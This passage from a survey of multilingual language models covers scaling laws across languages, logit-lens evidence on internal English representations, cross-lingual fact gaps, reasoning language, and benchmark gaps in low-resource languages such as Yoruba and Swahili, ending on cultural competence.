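L∞ plays the part of E, and D_t is again the text in the target language. The fitted φ is 0.11. Because it is positive, the loss from limited model size grows as languages are added. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own, thanks to transfer. From these exponents they worked out the cheapest way to add languages without raising the loss in the existing ones:

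| Number of languages | Model size | Total text | Text per language | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 0.83 | × 1.96 |
| Four times as many | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | × 0.68 | × 3.8 |

By this estimate the curse is mild, and adding a language takes slightly less than its proportional share of computation. But the calculation treats every token as new text. If a developer divided a trillion tokens equally among 50 languages, each would get 20 billion, and reaching that total in Swahili would take 26 passes over the Swahili text in this corpus. Most of the world's languages don't have as much text as the table requires.

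Foroutan and colleagues doubt that the number of languages is itself the problem. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, kept English at 40%, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to their text, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they sampled small languages more heavily, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss in the other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute these increases to limited model capacity and the noisy text of the smallest languages. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with proportional sampling the added languages get so little text that they can hardly affect the others, and the model can hardly learn them.

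Dag and colleagues compared models at the same amount of text per language and still found a penalty for adding languages. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss in the original 12 by an average of 0.080 in ordinary models. With mixture-of-experts models using 32 experts, the penalty fell by 83%, to 0.014. These models store many blocks of parameters, called experts, but use only a few for each token (here, one), which adds capacity with little extra computation. Going from 50 to 200 languages made the low-resource languages among the first 50 slightly worse in ordinary models but slightly better with 32 experts, apparently because the extra capacity let them benefit from the added languages.

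The average can hide losses in individual languages, though. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 to 200 languages and trained it until the average loss over the original 50 returned to its old level. This took 1.92 times the computation, and 32 of the 50 languages were still worse off than before. Returning all 50 to their old levels took up to 2.32 times the computation.

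Two other works suggest that capacity is not the most fundamental limit. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would need no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The proof concerns what is possible, and real models still got worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data, computation and evaluation method. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which describes a 20-trillion-token dataset, argues that carefully cleaning each language's text can make data quality the bottleneck instead of model size.

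A team that wants a model for one language can also train a finished multilingual model further on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch, using models with 2 billion parameters. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results until training had used 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Reaching even 144 billion tokens in Swahili would take 187 passes over the Swahili text in their corpus, so for a low-resource language, starting from a multilingual model is almost certainly the better choice.

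### From lower loss to better answers

All these laws predict loss, which matters to users only if lower loss goes with better answers. Cao and colleagues compared loss with scores on three tests of everyday reasoning and reading. Within a language, models with lower loss nearly always scored higher. The link was almost perfect in English and weaker in Japanese, where loss explained about two-thirds of the variation in scores.

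Results across languages are less consistent. In the ten-language comparison, a mix that was 81% English, following the proportions of the FineWeb corpora, had the worst total loss, 27.13. Cao and colleagues then looked for the mix with the best average accuracy over five European languages on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. They arrived at a mix that was 95.7% English, which scored 35.6%, against 34.3% for equal shares. Guessing would score 25%, so these models were weak and the gap may be noise. But a developer who judged mixes by this average would have little reason to include much text in other languages.

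Loss also depends on the test text. Longpre and colleagues mainly tested on pages held back from the web corpus that supplied the training text. In a language whose web pages come largely from Bible sites, a model could reach a low loss by predicting scripture well. The law includes the number of tokens but not their subject, so it cannot predict whether a model can answer a particular factual question, such as how people in Patna keep milk overnight. Text in other languages can lower the loss in Bhojpuri without containing anything about Bhojpuri-speaking households, and a model that has learned a fact in English may be unable to produce it in another language.

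The models in these studies are also small. The largest ordinary model had 8 billion parameters, and most had 3 billion or fewer. Dag and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 21 billion parameters, but it used only a little over 1 billion for each token. Interference and the curse weaken as models grow, so they are probably minor problems for the largest current models. The shortage of text remains a significant problem, because a larger model has no more Swahili to learn from than a small one.

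## English inside the model: internal representations and facts that do not cross languages

Researchers can tell from a model's answers alone that it does worse in Swahili than in English, but to find where the computation goes wrong they have to examine the intermediate steps, which open models let them do. The evidence only partly supports the popular guess that a model trained mostly on English converts every question into English internally, works out the answer there and translates it back.

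### Reading a model's layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model family that Meta released in 2023, has 80. The model starts with a list of 8,192 numbers for the token, and each layer adds to these numbers. The list at any given point is the token's state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a fixed table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token t a score z_t, which the model turns into a probability for the next token:

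p_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

The state has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step early, a method called the logit lens. For example, the researcher can multiply the state after layer 50 by the same table to see which words the model would probably produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" for the model to translate. The right answer is 花, "flower". They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could track both probabilities from layer to layer. In the 80-layer model, the typical pattern was this:

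| Layers | Likely output if the model stopped there |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No clear word, with probability spread over most of the vocabulary |
| 41–70 | The English word, such as "flower" |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word, such as 花 |

English dominated for 30 layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. The effect was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word then rose at least as early as that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser is the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, but only 13% of their Russian words were, and English seemed to dominate more in languages with few tokens of their own.

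### Newer models and other ways of reading them

The English phase also appears in ordinary sentences, but its strength varies widely between models. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Google's Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

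More multilingual training seems to make English less prominent inside the model. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared Llama 2, Aya 23 and Apertus on translation between languages other than English. English words stayed fairly probable through many layers of Llama 2, but were less probable in Aya 23 and least probable in Apertus.

They also found that how much English appears in the model's internal states depends on the method used to read them. They applied three methods to the same states on exam-style questions. The plain logit lens showed a large share of English. A "tuned" lens, which first adjusts each state to resemble the final one, mostly showed the language of the question. The third method compared each state with typical states for each language, without reading out words, and also found less English than the plain lens. None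 of these methods is neutral. The tuned lens, for instance, learns to predict the final output, so it may hide an English stage that exists. Even so, logit lens results alone are not enough to support the claim that a model "works in English".

### Shared concepts that lie near English

Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language, rather than concluding that the model translates into English. They suggested that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because so much of the training data was English. The logit lens can only express a state as words, so it would show the concept of a flower as its nearest word, the English "flower". In support, they found that most of a middle-layer state points in directions that have little to do with any output word, which leaves plenty of room for information other than English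 vocabulary.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea by altering the model's internal states during a run. They gave a smaller, 32-layer Llama 2 one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the state at one layer of the first run into the second. When they copied the state from an early layer, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. When they copied it from around layers 12 to 16, the model answered "lemon" in Italian, and when they copied it from a later layer, it answered "book" in Italian. The output language and the concept can therefore change separately.

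In a further experiment, they averaged the states for one concept over prompts in several languages and inserted the average. Translation improved, although the average should have been a useless mixture if each language had its own version of the concept. They found the same in six other models. This is good evidence that languages share states, but it doesn't settle whether the shared states are neutral. A model that had turned every word into English by that point would give the same result.

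Steering experiments test the English tilt more directly. Schut and colleagues computed the difference between a model's internal states for sentences on a chosen topic and for other sentences, then added this difference to the model's states as it generated text. If the internal space were fully language-neutral, differences computed from any language should steer the model equally well. Differences computed from English generally worked best, even better than those from the language the model was writing in. This isn't conclusive either, because the English differences may simply be less noisy, as the model was trained on more English.

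Current evidence suggests that models share much of their processing across languages, and that the shared part leans towards English in models trained mostly on English. The sharing is incomplete. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 the states for Japanese and Korean sentences never fully merge with the rest, even in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues tested only well-documented languages, so their results are weak evidence about Bhojpuri. Even so, a survey of benchmarks by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, cites the internal English pivot as something research has shown.

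### Facts that stay in one language

Models often can't state a fact in every language they write well, as they could if they stored every fact in a fully shared form. A model may answer a question correctly in the language in which it learned the fact but wrongly in another, which researchers call the cross-lingual knowledge gap. The gap is hard to measure because a model may have read the same fact in both languages.

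In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Only the German edition, for example, has an article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German. They sampled 100 such articles per language, all with at least 100 views in 2023, and had Google's Gemini write a question from each. Human annotators removed general-knowledge questions, added missing context and corrected the translations. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. Models had to answer from memory, and an LLM judge checked the answers against the article.

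"Overall success" is the share of cases the model got right in both the original language and the language of the test. "Transfer" is the same share, counting only the facts the model got right in the original language. Dividing overall success by transfer gives the share it got right in the original language, shown in the second column.

| Model | Right in original language | Transfer | Overall success |
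|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Even the best of these models, all from 2024 or early 2025, failed in other languages on about a third of the facts they got right in the original language. Transfer was easier between languages that share a script, including Indonesian and unrelated European languages, perhaps because names keep their spelling. It also depended on direction, with Gemini 2.0 Pro transferring 78.6% of facts from Hindi to other languages but only 59.6% from other languages to Hindi.

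Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62.3% with no hint to 70.0% when the prompt named the original language, 75.8% when it gave the article's title, and 96.0% when it included the article itself, still in the original language. The model could evidently understand the questions and write the answers, so most of its failures came from not recalling the fact.

A missing Wikipedia article does not prove that a fact is missing from the rest of the web in that language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed this doubt by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the accuracy in language A as

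accuracy = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in A and in B. The ratio β_B/β_A is what one appearance in the other language is worth. For English and Arabic it was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, so it took about 110 appearances in one language to match a single appearance in the other. At 7 billion parameters the ratio was 5.9%.

This failure occurs even without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of token numbers, and no facts crossed between the copies. When they instead translated Arabic word by word into English tokens before training, the ratio rose to 12.6%. The tokeniser therefore contributes to the knowledge gap as well as to cost, although 12.6% is still low. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training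 Data Interventions* (2026) likewise found at most limited transfer from English into Persian after removing the Persian text about the relevant people and things.

Larger models may have a milder problem. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still had clear gaps on ECLeKTic, but argue that the facts are mostly present in the models and the answers are just less stable in other languages. Asked in Hindi when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the right year, 1992. In other languages its answers varied but centred on about the same year. When the researchers averaged ten answers to each question, the original and translated versions agreed in about 90% of cases, though that figure depends on an automatic measure of answer similarity,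 so "most" is safer than "90%". Combining several answers raised transfer by up to 12 points.

The two accounts are compatible, because Gaber and colleagues trained small models on facts that appeared nowhere else, while the commercial models are far larger and were trained on much more text that links languages. Under either account, a user who asks only once can get the wrong year.

Giving a model documents to read mostly solves the recall problem, but not when the documents disagree. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia article in English and one in another language. When only one article contained the answer, the commercial models usually found it, whichever language the question was in. When the researchers put a conflicting answer in the English article, models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. People asking the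 same question in different languages could therefore get different answers from the same documents.

### The language of visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Most open ones do this in English even when the question and answer are in another language. A user who doesn't read English can't check the reasoning, so researchers have tried to make models reason in the user's language.

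Forcing a model to reason in the user's language can lower its accuracy. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the model's reasoning with a sentence in the user's language. On competition mathematics in 11 languages, this raised the share of reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98% in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. The same model's accuracy did not fall on primary-school problems.

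Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, measured the effect of the problem's language separately from that of the reasoning's language. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 53.6% of medium-difficulty problems when both the problem and the reasoning were in English. It solved 29.2% when the problem was in Swahili or Telugu and the reasoning was in English, but only 2.0% when the problem was in English and the reasoning had to be in Swahili or Telugu. Misreading the problem clearly lowered accuracy, but reasoning in those languages lowered it far more. The reasoning in Swahili and Telugu skipped necessary steps, used results in the wrong order or got stuck in loops.

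Much of this loss reflects a lack of training. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model for each of five languages. Both versions were trained on the same questions and answers, but with the reasoning written in that language for one and in English for the other. English reasoning scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average. In Swahili the gap was 12 points on competition mathematics, but on primary-school problems Swahili reasoning scored higher, 93.2% to 89.7%. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for reasoning in a given language. They found a similar average advantage for English, 1.3 to 4.1 points, with larger gaps in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

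Lasbordes and colleagues then replaced some middle layers of the Swahili model with those of a model trained to reason in English. The combined model still reasoned in Swahili and closed 60% of the average gap. This is some of the best evidence that the middle layers are useful in any language, since English-trained layers would otherwise be unlikely to work in a Swahili model.

Larger models seem to depend less on English. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, models did as well or better when they reasoned in English, but the difference was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, *x1* (2026) reports problems that a model solved only when it reasoned in a language other than English. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) suggests that reasoning in the local language may help with questions about local culture, because text in that language is more likely to contain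 the relevant knowledge. This is more a suggestion than a finding, though it would fit the results on facts.

### English-sounding answers

These mechanisms could plausibly explain why some replies are grammatical but sound translated. If a model selects nouns and verbs while its internal state is closest to English words, it may pick the Bhojpuri word that matches the English one instead of the word a speaker would use. The knowledge gap could also explain some English-centric assumptions. A model may have been trained on Hindi text about how households keep milk without electricity, but fail to recall it when asked in Bhojpuri and answer as if they had a refrigerator.

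Both explanations are conjecture. English instruction data and machine-translated web pages could produce the same phrasing and assumptions even if the model had no internal English stage. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to change the middle-layer states and see whether the phrasing or the advice became less English. The steering experiments came closest, but they changed only the topic of a sentence.

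There is also evidence that English assumptions do not carry over unchanged into every language. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five open models 20 requests for advice in six languages, with no cultural details. They translated all the answers into English and had another model guess which culture each one reflected. It usually picked the culture associated with the language of the question. This LLM judge may have been relying on stereotypes, but a model that did everything in English and translated only at the end should not have shown such a clear link between language and culture. The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse than those in English, despite their apparent cultural fit.

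## How much worse models perform outside high-resource languages

Language models usually score lower in low-resource languages than in English. Among models released in 2024, the gap ranged from about 6 points on some tasks to 55 on others. It has since narrowed considerably for Hindi and Bengali, but less for Yoruba. The strongest models of 2026 do well on exam questions in many languages with little text online.

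### How to express a gap

One pair of scores can support quite different claims. Suppose two generations of a model take the same test of four-option questions in English and in Yoruba (the scores are invented):

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| English score | 40% | 90% |
| Yoruba score | 28% | 72% |
| Gap in points | 12 | 18 |
| Yoruba score as a share of the English score | 70% | 80% |
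| Wrong answers in Yoruba for each one in English | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Answers known in English | 20% | 87% |
| Answers known in Yoruba | 4% | 63% |

The last two rows correct for guessing. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

The gap between English and Yoruba has widened in points but narrowed as a share of the English score. The relative measure makes weak models look better than they are, because guessing alone earns 25%. The older model scores 70% as high in Yoruba as in English, even though its Yoruba answers are barely better than guesses. Someone deciding whether to rely on the newer model in Yoruba should probably ignore the English score and look at its Yoruba score of 72%, which means that more than a quarter of its answers are wrong.

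### African languages in 2024

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets that cover 15 tasks and 64 African languages, and later added models from 2024. Its comparison with English uses a smaller set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. The tests of logical inference, exam knowledge and school mathematics come from *IrokoBench* (2024), which human translators produced from English tests. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, the best open model in the comparison.

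| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African average | Gap | Gemma 2, English | Gemma 2, African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a request | 86.2 | 78.4 | 7.8 | 84.0 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Logical inference | 89.2 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 67.8 | 43.7 | 24.1 |
| Exam knowledge | 88.0 | 63.1 | 24.9 | 75.6 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| School mathematics | 88.8 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 85.6 | 30.6 | 55.0 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

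Gemma 2 trailed GPT-4o by 4.5 points in English but by 22.5 in the African languages, so a hospital or bank that chose the open model for its English scores would have got much worse results in those languages than it expected. The first of the four tasks, and the most practical, is to sort a short request, such as "freeze account" or "cook time", into one of 40 types, as a bank's helpline or a voice assistant does. GPT-4o did this nearly as well in African languages as in English, while Gemma 2 got fewer than a third right.

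GPT-4o's performance dropped little on tasks that only required identifying what a text was about (the gap was 6.2 points on topic classification) and far more on tasks that required recalling exact facts or working through several steps. Part of the drop in mathematics came from how the testers prompted the model. In one Yoruba problem, a man plants 2 flowers a day for 15 days and 5 of the flowers fail to grow. GPT-4o stopped at 30. When the prompt included eight worked examples, it also subtracted the 5 and correctly answered 25.

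The scores are slightly higher than a user should expect, because Ojo and colleagues tried five wordings of each prompt for most tasks and reported the best result, whereas a user normally tries one. The evidence is also limited for 60% of the 64 languages, which appear in fewer than five of the datasets. Within the smaller set of 14 languages, Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes of web text, had the highest scores, and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, had the lowest.

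### Understanding and writing

Most benchmarks ask a model to pick an answer, which is weak evidence of how well it writes. They use this format partly for convenience. For example, *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), a multiple-choice test that follows Sri Lanka's national curriculum for Sinhala speakers, leaves out one level of schooling because the questions at that level require pupils to draw, write or fill in blanks.

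*AfroBench* includes writing tasks. One scores translations from 0 to 100 by how much their letters and words overlap with a human translation. GPT-4o scored 40.7 translating out of African languages and 35.1 translating into them. NLLB-200, an older translation model from Meta with only 3.3 billion parameters, beat it in both directions, with 47.8 and 40.4. The lower scores for translating into African languages are weak evidence for the common view that models understand more of a small language than they can produce, because overlap scores do not compare well between target languages, and Ojo and colleagues concede that such scores sometimes agree poorly with human judgement.

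Yoruba uses tone marks and underdots to distinguish words that otherwise look the same. In another test, the team removed all such marks from sentences in Yoruba, Igbo, Wolof, Fon and Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, and asked models to put them back. GPT-4o could not do this reliably, scoring 54.9, or 62.7 after seeing five examples. A much smaller model that the team had trained for the task scored 79.4.

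Where training data existed, specialised models beat the best prompted model by about 11.5 points on average. Shikwambane (2026) concludes in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* that making models bigger does not guarantee good results across all languages. She writes for Lelapa AI, which helped to build the benchmark and sells small models for African languages, so the company has an interest in that conclusion. The 2024 figures support her conclusion, though general models have improved a great deal since then.

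### Which gaps have narrowed

A few years ago, language models were close to unusable in some low-resource languages. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results on school science questions that translators had put into five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80.3% correctly in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. The Amharic score is far below what guessing would achieve, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 42.7% in Amharic. Between the two models, scores rose from 26.1% to 58.5% in Hausa, but only from 26.9% to 37.4% in Northern Sotho.

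Anthropic has published the best public record of how performance in each language has changed across successive models. It tested them on a professional translation of MMLU, a widely used English set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Each score is given as a percentage of the same model's English score. The scores for the 2024 models come from an older Anthropic table, and those for the 4.5 models come from *Multilingual support*, its page for software developers.

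| Language | Sonnet 3.5 v2 (2024) | Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025) | Haiku 3.5 (2024) | Haiku 4.5 (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 80.1% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 72.9% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 46.1% | 52.7% |

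Within about a year, scores in Hindi and Bengali had almost caught up with those in Spanish. In the Sonnet models, Yoruba scores rose by more points than either because they started so low, but they remained far behind. Most of the gain came with Sonnet 3.7, the first Sonnet that Anthropic tested with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before answering, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than from better Yoruba.

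The smaller and cheaper Haiku models lag more, which matters because cost often limits what a clinic or a school can use. Haiku 4.5's Yoruba score was 52.7% of its English score, so it answered at most 52.7% of the Yoruba questions correctly. Its average over the 14 languages other than English was still 90% of its English score.

Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a language-industry press article, uses OpenAI's 2025 results to compare GPT-5 with the company's earlier o3 model on translated MMLU. GPT-5's reasoning version was slightly worse than o3 in Arabic and four European languages but marginally better in languages including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The version that answers without long reasoning was marginally weaker than o3 in all 13 languages.

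Developers' headline figures for 2026 are mostly averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives 94.0% on Global MMLU, a version of the same exam in 42 languages that include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. On MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, the model scored 93.0%. Neither figure shows how well it did in Yoruba. But an average of 94.0% leaves a total shortfall of 252 points across the 42 languages, so the model could have scored 50% or lower in at most five of them, and if it did so in five, its scores in the rest must have been almost perfect. The very large gaps of 2024 therefore cannot still be common among the languages on this test.

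Progress on a translated exam may not fully carry over to other questions. Google reports that its largest open Gemma 4 model averages 88.4% on translated MMLU, against 70.7% for Gemma 3 27B, a gain of 17.7 points. On *INCLUDE-2.0*, which uses questions from local exams in 91 languages, the same two models scored 67.3% and 59.9%, a gain of 7.4 points. The two tests differ in languages and in how the testers prompted the models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

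### Questions from local exams

When an American test is translated into Yoruba, its questions still reflect what an American examiner considered important. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) instead uses over 220,000 four-option questions collected from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. It covers 91 languages, including 32 from Africa and 14 from India, and extends *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which covered 44.

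The team had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English so that each model could answer it in both the original language and English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by the kind of knowledge they need, and its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Some questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Others concern regional facts, which are either covered by major English reference works or, like facts about folk practices and traditional instruments, found mostly in local sources. The last two columns of the table give scores on these two kinds of regional fact in the original language.

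| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, in English | Widely documented regional facts | Locally documented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.6% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 43.1% |
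| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 47.0% | 38.4% | 29.5% |

The strongest models did better in the original language than in English, which reverses the usual gap. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model may recall a local fact more easily in the language most relevant to that fact, and add that poor translation could produce the same pattern. Poor translation probably explains a fair part of the reversal. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 5.6 points higher in the original language on questions whose answers do not depend on the region, where local knowledge should not help, and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations.

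Even so, a model that could hardly process the original questions could not have scored this well on them. These scores are the best evidence for optimism about low-resource languages. The best models can answer exam questions in many of these languages despite the shortage of text, though the average also includes languages with plenty of text.

Weaker models still tend to score higher in English than in the original language. On questions about regional facts, 18 of the 20 open models did so, by up to 11 points. Larger open models were more accurate overall, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that size alone narrows the gap between the two languages.

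Models seem to lack some facts regardless of the language they are asked in. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either version. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. Improving a model's Ewe will not give it a fact about Ghana that it lacks. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same result, so the true share of missing facts may be somewhat lower.

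The overall ranking is also an unreliable guide to the best model for a particular language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first overall, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of those leads were statistically clear, so the best model for the other 28 is uncertain. Rankings differed most from the overall order in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe.

Models score much lower on harder questions. *IndicParam* (2025) has over 13,000 questions in 11 Indian languages with little or very little data. The questions come from the linguistics and literature papers of UGC-NET, the exam that qualifies university lecturers in India. Of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, only Gemini 2.5 averaged above 45%. The questions are at postgraduate level, and most speakers of the languages would fail them too. There are no matching questions in English, so the scores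 measure how much the models of 2025 did not know about these languages, but not how much worse they performed than in English.

### Health, local rules and safety

An exam score is only indirect evidence about the advice people get. Anthropic's September card reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, which grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against expert-written criteria. The card does not break this score down by language, although it states that "output quality varies by language", so a nurse who works in Yoruba cannot tell from the score how well the model would answer in Yoruba.

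*INCLUDE-2.0* comes a little closer to everyday needs, with a group of questions whose answers vary by country. They cover rules on prescriptions, speed limits and civil procedure, along with some disputed points of history and religion. In the original languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 77.7% of these right, GPT-5.5 76.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 75.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run cheaply on local machines, got 36.9%. Even the best of these models got 22.3% wrong, a high error rate for someone who wants to know whether a pharmacy may sell a drug without a prescription.

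The language of a request can also affect a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. LLM judges also varied in how reliable they were compared with human reviewers, so an automatic safety score in Telugu may be less trustworthy than one in English.

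## Cultural competence and why data coverage limits it

Cultural competence has at least three parts. The first is knowing facts about a culture, such as that people in Singapore reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. The second is respecting its norms, such as how bluntly an employee may ask for time off. The third is fitting local circumstances by suggesting only things that the person can get or do.

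Sitaram's slides for a 2025 talk, *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, describe a police officer in India whose knees hurt from long hours of standing and walking. A chatbot recommends exercises with a Nordic track (a skiing machine), foam balance trainers and wall-mounted bars. The exercises may well help, and the reply is not rude, but an Indian police station is unlikely to have the equipment. A model could answer every quiz question about India correctly and still give this advice.

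### Quiz questions about everyday life

Quizzes mainly test knowledge. One of the best known is *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). People described customs from their own lives, and a chatbot helped them turn these into four-option questions. Five people from the region then answered each question, and the team kept the 1,696 questions on which at least four agreed. The questions cover 45 countries and regions and are all in English, so a model's weak Bengali cannot lower its score on Bangladesh.

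In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false separately and has to get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets 88.5% of independent true-or-false judgements right will get all four right only 61% of the time. But the multiple-choice format also makes some answers possible to guess without reading the question. Chiu and colleagues scored 40.4%, against 25% for random guessing, by using software to pick the option whose words were most closely related to the country's name.

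Models did especially badly when a question had more than one right answer. In the hard version, they averaged 20.9% on such questions and 49.6% on the rest, a gap of 28.7 points. The gap for people was 6.1 points. Asked what utensils Chinese people use every day, a model may accept chopsticks and reject spoons, though both are right.

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. Five people from each place answered in their own words, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. On average, 16 models scored 79.2% for the United States in English, 50.8% for Iran in Persian, 21.2% for Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12.2% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Automatic matching can miss correct answers in languages with many word forms, so the Amharic score may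 be somewhat too low. Even so, scores on a multiple-choice version in English followed nearly the same pattern (correlation 0.93).

Myung and colleagues found that 48% of the wrong answers they examined about Ethiopia were stereotypes. GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. Its answers about Azerbaijan often described other countries in the Caucasus, and some were in Turkish.

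Asking the same questions everywhere lets researchers compare places, but some questions make no sense locally. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* that *BLEnD* includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

### Countries and languages as stand-ins for cultures

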